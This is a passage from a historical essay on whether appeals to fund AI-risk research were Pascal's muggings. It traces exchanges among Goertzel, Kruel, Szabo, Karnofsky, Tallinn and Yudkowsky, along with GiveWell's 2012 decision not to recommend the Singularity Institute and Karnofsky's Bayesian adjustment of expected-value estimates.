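A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong developed that suspicion into a better argument. Any one person can make only a small difference to a global risk, but that is also true of many worthwhile causes. The commenter was more bothered that even unlimited funding might reduce the total risk by only about 1%, and that even this figure could be far too high because people are bad at estimating such small probabilities. If so, the small-difference version of the charge applies to the whole field, not just to one donor. Someone replied that tiny efforts have disproportionate effects in many of the worlds we might be living in, and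 that the commenter probably had no grounds for being 97% sure that humanity has so little control over its future.

### The "Scary Idea" and the first accusations

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had also spoken at the 2009 summit, published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" on 29 October 2010. He agreed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but objected to the institute's stronger claim that anyone who built such an AI without first proving it safe would probably cause human extinction.

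Goertzel wrote that he had never found a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself. In his reconstruction, an AI without a provably safe design would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superhuman ability. The vast majority of possible minds don't share human values, so this AI probably wouldn't either, and human values are so complicated and fragile that getting them even slightly wrong would be a disaster. He thought the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them.

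He also expected someone to ask, "but what if it IS true?" He answered that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it's likely. This is close to the pressure version of the charge, because he refused to let the stakes make up for the lack of such an argument.

On LessWrong, one commenter responded with the kind of calculation Goertzel had objected to. The commenter valued stopping AI development at 0, continuing safely at 1, and the end of humanity at −1,000,000. If the Scary Idea implies a 1% chance of the end, continuing has an expected value of about −9,999. Even if Goertzel gave the idea only a 1% chance of being right, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 and continuing would still be worth about −99. The commenter concluded that Goertzel could not really be keeping the idea in mind, though he had said people should.

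A second commenter asked whether this was a Pascal's mugging and decided it wasn't, because 1% chances come up all the time. In a real mugging, you consider one wildly improbable outcome and ignore countless others that are just as improbable. The commenter's smaller complaint was that the calculation treats the other 99% as a single block in which everything goes well.

Another participant disagreed, saying that 1% was two or three orders of magnitude too high and that the error in a Pascal's mugging was present here too. This comment makes the tiny-probability version of the charge, and I think it is the one most likely to be called the first.

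Lowering the estimate isn't enough to change the conclusion, however. At 1 in 100,000, the calculation still gives −9 for continuing. The participant's other argument is a stronger objection because it concerns the risk of slowing down. Developers who believe the Scary Idea will slow down, which makes it more likely that someone less careful builds the first advanced AI.

Comment threads stay open for years, so the date of Goertzel's essay doesn't establish when this exchange took place. Links to Yudkowsky's 2009 post help a little with the dating. Before November 2010, people linked to it in discussions of cryonics and general topics. On 1 November somebody linked to it in the thread about Goertzel's essay, and on 29 December somebody did so in a thread about one of the institute's fundraising drives. Links to a rebuttal don't prove that anyone had made the charge, but they suggest that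 by the end of 2010 the institute's supporters felt a need to answer it.

### Kruel accepts the risk

Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, pursued the question in "Should we discount extraordinary implications?" in December 2011. By then, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published his own objections to this kind of reasoning. Not all critics considered AI catastrophe improbable. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Kruel agreed that badly designed AI had at least a 20% chance of wiping out humanity.

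Kruel distrusted the chain of conclusions that people built on top of AI risk. His example was Yudkowsky's remark that our descendants, spread across the galaxies in 200 million years, would hardly wish we had given up a supercluster of galaxies to save 80% of Earth's species instead of 20%. Kruel agreed that research on safe AI was a better use of charity than environmental work, but he couldn't accept the value of colonising a distant supercluster as a sensible reason to disregard the extinction of most species on Earth.

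Yudkowsky answered that someone who rejects a conclusion should be able to point to the faulty premise or step. Kruel admitted that he couldn't, but pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't do so for the mugger's argument either. Another reader argued that most people can't find the flaw in a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, but are still right to say it won't work.

Kruel also noted that you can find every premise of an argument likely but its conclusion unlikely. If an argument needs seven independent premises, each 80% likely, the chance that all seven are true is 21%. That is a good reason to lower an estimate, though 21% is far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging. In March 2012 he returned to the subject in "Risks from AI and Charitable Giving", which separated the claims a donor would have to accept.

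He told Yudkowsky that to persuade people like Karnofsky and the mathematical physicist John Baez, the institute would have to show both that the risk was higher than they believed and that contributing could make a difference. Otherwise they would go on describing it in terms of Pascal's mugging. The second requirement corresponds to the small-difference version of the charge.

### Szabo on poor evidence

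In July 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo gave the charge a new name, "Pascal's scams", which he defined as movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, the LessWrong thread about his essay, he confirmed in his comments that he meant singularitarians, the people who expect AI to transform the world. He included among them Robin Hanson, whose leverage penalty was then the most promising defence against the mugger.

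Szabo's example, which the blog post *Probability* (2013) reprints, is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Someone who doesn't mind risk or delay should be willing to spend nearly $1 million worth of effort on it. Szabo accepted this reasoning for lotteries with known odds. But outside lotteries, he argued, a low estimate nearly always comes from poor evidence, and with poor evidence nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 1 billion chance, which would make the same prize worth only $1.

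Szabo borrowed an idea from James Franklin, who calls such estimates "low-weight probabilities", meaning that a little more evidence could change them a lot. According to Szabo, new evidence is as likely to divide the probability by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor, and the factor is larger when the original evidence is worse.

This is the ungrounded-number version of the charge, and it needs one more premise than it first appears to. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion, the average is about 1 in 2,000 and the effort is still worth $500,000. Symmetrical uncertainty can even help the scam. Suppose someone expects new evidence to make a 1 in 1,000 chance either ten times higher or ten times lower, with equal probability. The average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 200, so they should already estimate the chance to be about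 five times higher.

Szabo's argument therefore depends on a further claim, made in parentheses, that human imagination and bias make new evidence more likely to lower the estimate. This is plausible for stories that spread because they are exciting or frightening, but it is a claim about how people come to believe things, so it has to be checked for each belief. Szabo also had a more direct reason for doubt about AI. He had earlier called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" and argued that growth that looks exponential eventually levels off unless physicists discover something new.

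He had also complained about the burden of proof, writing that sceptics don't have to debunk "quasi-plausible catastrophic scenarios", or pay for work against them, just because someone has invented them. This is the pressure version of the charge, and it can be fair even if the scenario later turns out to be likely.

The first person to reply in the LessWrong thread said that he had misrepresented the institute, whose staff had rejected Pascalian arguments and said that the risks were quite probable. Someone answered that, if so, the institute had a serious public relations problem. Another participant complained that Yudkowsky would not give a probability or a date when last asked. Calling the risks "quite probable" is different from giving them a one-in-a-billion chance, but outsiders would have found the claim hard to check without a number.

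The best reply to Szabo came from a commenter who asked what justifies confidence that a project will fail. We can dismiss perpetual motion machines because well-tested laws of physics rule them out, and we can expect slow progress on an old mathematical problem because many people have already failed to solve it. But hardly anyone had tried to work out how to make advanced AI safe. The problem might be impossibly hard or it might yield to standard mathematics, and the size of the stakes was no evidence either way. This also answers the reader who had defended Kruel by citing perpetual motion machines, since no comparable law counted against AI safety.

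Another commenter suggested that reasoning becomes Pascalian when you believe something can't happen but still give it a small probability in case your understanding of the world is wrong. The commenter's examples were heaven and hell. A danger that you believe is real, and that people might be able to avert, doesn't fit this description even if they will probably fail.

The critics in the thread then moved to the small-difference version. One argued that a donation matters only if the institute succeeds where everyone else would have failed, and compared this to finding a basket in which all the good-looking eggs are rotten and the one bad-looking egg is fresh. A supporter replied that there were no other eggs, because nobody else was working on the problem. Better-funded organisations might well do a better job if the danger became widely known, but that hadn't happened yet. A critic answered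 that being alone in the field didn't show what more money would achieve. To find that out, the critic said, supporters should estimate the odds of a hostile AI both with the institute poorly funded and with it well funded, and compare the two.

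## What part did it play in GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute?

The charge played a supporting part. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, called the case for funding the institute a Pascal's mugging in 2010 and 2011, and then published a mathematical argument for discounting such appeals. But when he explained in May 2012 why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, he mostly argued that its plan was mistaken and its record was poor. He used the charge against supporters who replied that the stakes were so high that none of this mattered.

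### What Karnofsky meant in 2010

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and Karnofsky first answered them in June 2010 in a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it was a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think that giving to the institute was a strong way to do good.

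In the comments that August, a reader named Paul Crowley asked whether even a fairly small reduction in existential risk wouldn't do more good than the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the literal claim, and said that lowering the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would justify a lot of investment. But he had discussed many proposals, and none had convinced him that it would improve humanity's chances by more than ordinary good works do, or by enough that funding it wouldn't mean falling for a Pascal's mugging. It also bothered him that the arguments he heard would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff.

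Nick Beckstead replied with a comparison to voting. In some swing states, a voter has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and it would be odd to call voting in an important one a mugging. An equal chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point amounts to an expected cut of one in a billion. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because millions of people vote and very few work on existential risk.

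Beckstead was answering the small-difference version of the charge, but Karnofsky said that wasn't his complaint. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used "Pascal's mugging" to mean the ungrounded-number version, a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, because all he had to go on was a "story someone told me with no serious empirical grounding".

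Beckstead then suggested setting a minimum probability. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to boom in 30 years, but he would put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or more, and he thought people could do the same for existential risks. Karnofsky refused to set any minimum for the institute's chance of success, even 1 in 10^(3↑↑↑↑3). If he ever gave a higher number, he said, it would be because his brain couldn't assign such a low one to a vague hypothesis. He accepted that anyone who felt sure the chance was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

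Karnofsky's position has the same gap as Szabo's argument about poor evidence, because not knowing how low a chance is doesn't justify assuming the lowest figure. He needed a reason to favor low estimates, and he offered one a year later.

These comments date from August 2010, about two months before Goertzel published his essay on the "Scary Idea". Karnofsky therefore has a better claim to having made the charge first than the LessWrong commenter who responded to that essay.

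### The institute and a donor reply

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. According to his notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for more money. Karnofsky agreed that AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products.

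He also mentioned people who had told him he didn't need to be convinced, since the project was worthwhile even at an infinitesimal probability of success. He called this argument a Pascal's mugging. The institute's side agreed with him: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

Someone connected with the institute later objected that Murray ran a student programme and couldn't speak for the organisation. Karnofsky replied that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and a colleague had sent corrections to the notes. The disavowal therefore seems to have reflected more than the opinion of one junior person.

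Murray's group pointed Karnofsky to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had then become a donor. The two men spoke by phone in May 2011 and exchanged emails until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) hardly disagreed about when AI might arrive. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance that someone would build AI with general human-level abilities within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared the situation to that of a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the timing isn't ideal.

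Karnofsky and Amodei disagreed with Tallinn about whether the institute's research would be useful. Karnofsky compared it to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei objected that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not help the bomb squad by thinking up ideas for it, and should perhaps work on other problems.

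Karnofsky expected that people using more limited AI systems would overtake the institute's work long before it was needed. Failing that, he thought the first generally intelligent AI would resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn gave this second scenario less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, because he thought it required too many things to be true at once. He suggested Karnofsky must be at least 99% sure of it, and Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

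Being 99% confident that the research doesn't matter still leaves a 1% chance that it does, which is large when everyone's life is at stake. Karnofsky noticed that they disagreed partly about philosophy, including how to act on low probabilities. Two months later he published his own answer to that question.

### The Bayesian adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Karnofsky criticized a way of choosing charities in which a donor multiplies several guesses together to estimate how much good a dollar does. The result is very rough, but it seems as likely to be too low as too high, so the donor treats it as the expected value and gives to whichever charity scores highest. As one example, Karnofsky cited the many people who had told him that charities working against human extinction must be best, because "any imaginable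 probability of success" would be enough.

He did not object to doing as much expected good as possible, and he described himself as risk-neutral in his giving. He objected to treating a rough estimate as an expected value before combining it with prior knowledge. Suppose a donor can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If the donor takes that guess literally, the child drowns. Taking estimates literally also gives charities a reason to hide the details of their work, since details might lower the estimate.

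Karnofsky's simplest illustration compared a restaurant that had three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that had 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same method gives the first restaurant about 3.97 stars and the second about 4.70.

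#### The formula

For charities, Karnofsky used a model whose mathematics Amodei had worked out. It starts with a prior, which describes the amount of good that actions of this kind usually do, before anyone looks at the particular case. Karnofsky's prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread, and about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

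Then comes an estimate, *X*, of the good that one particular action will do. The estimate has an error that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation *e*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines the two into an average:

adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The formula weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to *X*/(*e*² + 1), where *X* is the estimate and *e* is its error. An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes 9.9, so one can take it almost literally. With an error of 1 it becomes 5, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1.

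Karnofsky assumed that the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the claimed amount, so he set the error equal to the claim. Substituting *X* for *e* gives an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1), shown in the middle column below. The last column shows the adjusted value if the error stays at 1 however large the claim becomes.

| Claimed value, *X* | Adjusted value if the error is *X* | Adjusted value if the error is 1 |
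|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 500 |

When the claim becomes ten times larger, its weight in the average becomes about a hundred times smaller, so the product of the two falls. The last column shows how much this fall depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error grew only as fast as the square root of *X*, the adjusted value would be *X*/(*X* + 1), which keeps rising toward 1.

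#### Why it answers the mugger

Karnofsky offered this as an answer to the mugging because it removes the mugger's advantage. A cautious victim who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001 × *X*, and the mugger can overcome any such discount by naming a larger *X*. Under Karnofsky's formula, a larger claim makes the offer worse. A claim of a million is worth 100 to the cautious victim and about a millionth under the formula. He thought this matched common sense, because a threat to harm one person should move us more than a threat to harm 100, and much more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

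The prior also gave him a reason to lean toward the low end, something he had lacked in 2010. Most actions do a modest amount of good, so a very rough estimate of a vast amount is more likely to be mistaken than correct.

A large claim can still have a high value after the adjustment if better evidence reduces the error. If 100 independent estimates all come out at 10, each with an error of 10, their average has an error of only 1, so the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky said this was why he gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

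He didn't recommend running the formula on real charities. Nobody knows how much good the average charity does, or even which charities to include in the average. He trusted his intuitions more than the model, and said he would probably keep objecting to literal estimates even if the model turned out to be flawed. An opponent therefore can't settle the matter by finding a mistake in the mathematics.

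### Objections to the adjustment

The most damaging reply came from Carl Shulman, who had worked for the institute. He objected on LessWrong that a bell-curve prior falls away far too quickly. It gives a charity a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above average, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven above. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A donor with Karnofsky's prior would have had to dismiss real successes as practically impossible.

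Shulman turned this into what he called a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilisation, then some past projects, such as asteroid tracking, did an immense amount of good. The prior implies that no charity can do that much good, so humanity must be heading for early extinction or a cramped future. This conclusion is absurd, because an assumed bell curve of charities' impact is not evidence about the fate of civilisation.

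Shulman also denied that the adjustment solved the mugging. The AI in Yudkowsky's puzzle uses a Solomonoff prior, which gives far more probability to extreme outcomes than a bell curve does. The formula *X*/(*X*² + 1) doesn't apply to such a prior, and Shulman thought that using a bell curve without justification amounted to assuming the problem away. Karnofsky answered that he hadn't committed to any particular distribution, and that many people whose priors were closer to his hadn't noticed what those priors implied about the mugging.

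Another commenter used Karnofsky's own figure of 99.99% against him, arguing that someone 99.99% sure that the right prior has a thin tail, like a bell curve's, still gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a fat-tailed one. If the stakes are high enough, the commenter argued, that chance determines what the person does.

Karnofsky later said that the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong post from March 2013, helps to show why with a toy example. An invention called a metawidget has about a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that it is worth 100. The report makes that value four times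 as likely relative to the others, but it still contributes only 4 units of expected value for every 50 from the outcome worth 1.

So far this supports Karnofsky. But if the rare outcome were worth 10,000 and no less likely, it would contribute 400 units for every 50, and a donor would be right to care mainly about it.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* also describes a prior that meets Karnofsky's condition without ruling out much. Under this prior, 1 charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million can save at least 100,000. The second result is a hundred times greater and a thousand times rarer, so its expected contribution is only ten times smaller. Fairly modest evidence could make up the difference. Most of those million charities aren't even trying to do anything on that scale, so a prior of one in a million is less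 forbidding than it sounds. Everyday evidence also often overcomes much longer odds. When you run into a friend in a foreign country, the odds against its being that person may have been billions to one, but you soon become almost certain that it is.

The post applies the same reasoning to Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar. If that estimate is either right or worthless, a donor who cares only about people alive today would prefer aid to poor countries only if they gave the estimate less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Karnofsky would need a strong reason to be that confident the estimate is wrong, and a general impression that charities usually disappoint isn't one.

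Adjusting an estimate this way also risks counting the prior twice. Oscar Cunningham, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that people who estimate a charity's value have already used their own priors, so a reader should adjust their figures only where the reader's priors differ from theirs. Suppose an analyst gets a raw result of 10 with an error of 1, combines it with Karnofsky's prior and reports 5. If a donor mistakes that 5 for a raw result and adjusts it again, it falls to 2.5 without any new evidence. Cunningham's warning matters less for a quick calculation whose author never asked how common such results are.

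Several readers doubted that a bell curve suited the subject. A programme to deflect asteroids will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world, but under a bell curve centred on zero it would be about as likely to kill billions of people as to save them. Karnofsky replied that he was describing errors in people's estimates, not the asteroid itself. Someone who has to guess the probability of a catastrophe, and then guess how far a programme would reduce it, can go wrong in many ways.

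The objections leave Karnofsky with a good reason to distrust rough estimates, but no general proof that extreme ones are worthless, and he didn't claim more than that. In 2013 he said that he agreed with the post's title, and that the adjustment rules out only a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument for its own effectiveness. He had already judged the institute by that standard.

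### The refusal of May 2012

GiveWell at first treated the institute as outside its scope, which covered areas such as international aid. That reason for staying silent no longer applied once it started GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of charity. Karnofsky explained why he did not recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where most of the interested readers were.

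The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that it had built such a system, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and nobody could have tested this one before staking the world on it.

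Karnofsky thought the institute had also neglected a safer design, AI that works as a tool rather than an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out. A tool, like Google Maps, does the same calculation and shows the answer to a person, who decides what to do. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too. He believed the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

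His remaining objection was that the plan depended on a very specific picture of the future. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. Overall, he expected the institute's work to have no effect, and thought any effect it did have would raise the risk of human extinction.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. He thought that it had few impressive endorsements and no objectively impressive achievements, that its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI research, and that they believed in their own superior rationality without good evidence. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

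#### "But if there's even a chance"

Karnofsky turned to the mugging only after all this, in three short paragraphs. Supporters often told him that the institute's goal was so important that it would be a good investment even if its arguments were weak, its staff unimpressive and its probability of success tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts. He added that the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument too. Yudkowsky had written in the LessWrong comments on GiveWell's post the previous August that he kept telling colleagues to stop using "small probability of large impact" arguments.

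In 2010 Karnofsky had applied the charge to the existential risk projects themselves, because he could find no basis for estimating their chances. By 2012 he was applying it only to a fallback argument that some supporters made. In the same comment thread, for example, one reader who thought the institute had a small chance of success asked whether it might still be rational to support it.

Karnofsky's case depended on the passage more than its length suggests. Salamon's estimate made the institute look like a bargain even after a thousandfold cut, so a donor who trusted her calculation could accept a 90% chance that the work was irrelevant, allow for poor management, and still reach the same conclusion. To reject that conclusion, Karnofsky had to either distrust the calculation, as he did in his argument about estimates, or believe that the institute's work would do more harm than good.

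Karnofsky believed both, and the second belief is enough to block the appeal to vast stakes, because if donations make extinction more likely on balance, having more lives at stake makes donating worse. A donor who shared his view of agents and tools therefore had a reason to refuse that didn't depend on the Pascal's mugging objection, but a donor who merely thought the work unlikely to help still needed a reply to the argument from stakes. Karnofsky recognised the importance of that argument, and wrote that these issues lay behind many of the differences between the institute's supporters and donors to GiveWell's top charities.

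The charge fits the fallback argument well, because people who used that argument conceded that the probability was tiny and said this didn't matter. Tallinn put the risk in double digits, so the charge doesn't fit him. Karnofsky also didn't say that AI catastrophe was too unlikely to worry about. He listed the usual doubts about how soon advanced AI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people, and said he would find the institute's case strong if those were the only objections.

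He also considered reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause and planned to investigate it. He didn't think the institute was entitled to donations just because it was the only organisation in its field. People who cared about existential risk could put their money into a fund and wait for a better recipient, which would also give the institute a reason to improve.

### Open Philanthropy and AI risk

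Karnofsky remained interested in catastrophes but was wary of the institute's vocabulary. In a January 2014 conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he told Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the renamed institute, that he was interested in "GCRs" and not in "x-risks". GCRs are global catastrophic risks, which include disasters most of humanity would survive. A donor can justify working on those by counting people alive today, without multiplying by trillions of future lives.

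GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led and which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a priority. That year it gave about $5.5 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $500,000 to MIRI, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI and another $3.75 million to MIRI.

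Karnofsky explained in September 2016 that he had changed his mind after getting to know the field better. He had previously assumed that AI researchers had good reasons for not worrying, and had thought that the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them.

Karnofsky didn't defend the new funding with the argument he had rejected in 2012. In May 2016 he had put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, but even a 1% chance of success is far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky's estimate is evidence against the view that advanced AI is too remote to matter. It doesn't resolve the small-difference version of the charge,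 because it is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that a grant averts a disaster.

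## How did Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute answer?

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute answered that they didn't argue from tiny probabilities and that anyone doing so on their behalf should stop. Yudkowsky also argued that a donor's small share in a promising effort is nothing like a Pascal's mugging. In 2013 he proposed a rule for AI under which his original puzzle doesn't arise in a universe the size of ours. These replies answer the tiny-probability version of the charge well, but they do less to answer Karnofsky, who doubted that anybody knew the probabilities.

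### The disavowals

In his August 2011 comment on Karnofsky's post about expected value estimates, Yudkowsky wrote that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using "small probability of large impact" arguments. He had told supporters of cryonics the same. He thought people who couldn't argue for a medium probability of a large impact shouldn't bother.

His reason was that such an argument ends the discussion. If the argument works at any probability, there is no point in asking what the probability is. A listener who notices one side trying to end a discussion can reasonably guess that continuing it would go badly for that side. Critics make the same complaint in the pressure version of the charge, so Yudkowsky agreed with them on this point.

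But in the same comment, Yudkowsky called any plan for the world's philanthropy "just stupid" if it didn't spend $10 million a year, about twenty times the institute's budget, on Friendly AI. He believed that smarter-than-human intelligence was very likely to have an extremely large impact, and that people could do something about it.

Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's executive director, published its official reply to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, in July 2012. He discussed the mugging in only a few sentences, writing that Steven Kaas would soon explain some problems with Karnofsky's posts on the subject, that leading figures such as Yudkowsky didn't use the argument, and that the institute considered the probability of a large impact "not tiny".

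Muehlhauser spent far longer on Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He reduced the case to four claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what we like, people can improve the odds that they will, and the work should start now. The case doesn't require a sudden jump to superhuman ability. For example, if computers are already plentiful when someone works out the software, the world could go from one AI to ten billion as fast as people can copy files.

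This is a fair reply to the tiny-probability version. Although each extra requirement makes a scenario less likely, each extra route to it makes it more likely. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance, there is a 49% chance that at least one happens. But Muehlhauser gave no such figures. He also opened with Bostrom's argument that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. An existential catastrophe would then mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, so preventing one should dominate our decisions. For this argument, Muehlhauser claimed only that such a catastrophe was "plausible this century".

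Karnofsky thanked him but didn't accept his opening argument that the size of the loss should make existential risk the dominant consideration. He thought Muehlhauser had explained how good it would be to solve the problem of AI, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for money, whereas Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think it enough to compare it with others in its field. Karnofsky guessed that much of this disagreement came from "relatively deep worldview differences" related to the debate over Pascal's mugging.

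Muehlhauser agreed and again referred him to Kaas's forthcoming post, probably the March 2013 post on Bayesian adjustment. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would qualify an organisation to work on AI risk in general, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within ten years if donors kept their money in a fund. It was a good question, because waiting for a better recipient makes sense only if one is likely to appear.

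The argument resumed in the comments on the March 2013 post. Karnofsky wrote that many readers considered a Pascal's mugging type of argument enough to make a charity outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who "these mysterious hosts of silly people" were. He replied that he had invented the term for something he thought was a fallacy, and that he was fairly sure a large majority of LessWrong wouldn't pay the mugger.

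One participant answered with a link to the thread about the institute's 2011 fundraising drive, where readers had discussed the claim of eight lives per dollar. Another suggested offering people 3↑↑↑3 units of utility for everything in their bank accounts to see who accepts. Hardly anyone would, but Karnofsky meant people who would give to a charity with a tiny chance of success because the stakes were so high, not people who would pay a stranger with magic powers. Yudkowsky's 2011 comment is better evidence that such people existed, since he is unlikely to have repeatedly told his colleagues to stop making an argument that none of them made.

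### Seven per cent and 1 in 2,000

Someone in the same thread brought up Salamon's calculation and misremembered it as giving a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to disown the argument on MIRI's behalf if the probability in it was no higher than that. He said he didn't take up long-term projects at such odds, though he would sometimes avoid doing something because of a danger that small.

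The video turned out to give 7%. Yudkowsky didn't necessarily agree with the figure, but he said it was "not a case of Pascal's Wager on its face", because sane people start internet companies with odds like that.

Yudkowsky was applying a minimum probability, which is a stricter test than expected value. Salamon's bargain was still a bargain after a thousandfold cut, but dividing her 7.68% by about 150 brings it down to 1 in 2,000, which is low enough to disqualify it under Yudkowsky's rule. A sceptic could get there by lowering Salamon's 30% chance that current work makes the difference to 0.2%.

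Yudkowsky never set an exact minimum probability worth acting on. In his April 2013 essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that people who organise their lives around a long shot at an enormous prize, with odds of perhaps 1 in 10,000, will almost certainly fail. In a comment under the essay, the writer, apparently also Yudkowsky, called a one-off chance of 0.1% low enough to ignore and 10% much too high to leave out of a major decision, but was uncomfortable with building a life around even a 10% chance. By that standard, Salamon's 7% is high enough to act on but an uncomfortable basis for a career.

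The participant who had misremembered the figure then raised a better objection, that the donor's probability is the one that matters. Suppose someone announces a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His listeners don't believe the 50%, but they pay anyway because, with so many lives at stake, a much smaller chance seems enough. They are acting on a tiny probability even though the speaker never argued from one. In the same way, an institute can sincerely disavow Pascalian arguments and still receive money from people who are persuaded by them.

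### A large effort and a single dollar

Many people working on AI risk would say that the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance of success, but that any one donation has almost no chance of changing the outcome. In a note added to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky wrote that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applied to whole projects, because each added dollar in a large effort that either succeeds or fails will always account for a very small share of the probability. He thought the reasoning became a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome was improbable and someone used the stakes to shut down discussion of where the next dollar should go.

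Invented figures show how this works. Suppose that every dollar spent on a project adds equally to its chance of success.

| Project | Total cost | Chance that it succeeds | Chance added by $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $200 million | 5% | 1 in 40 million |
| Hopeless programme | $200 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| One person's long shot | $100 | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |

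Yudkowsky's rule allows a gift to the research programme but not to the hopeless programme or the long shot. The hopeless programme is an easy case. The long shot is harder, because $100 buys exactly the same chance there as in the research programme. A donor who cares only about what her own money achieves has no reason to prefer either.

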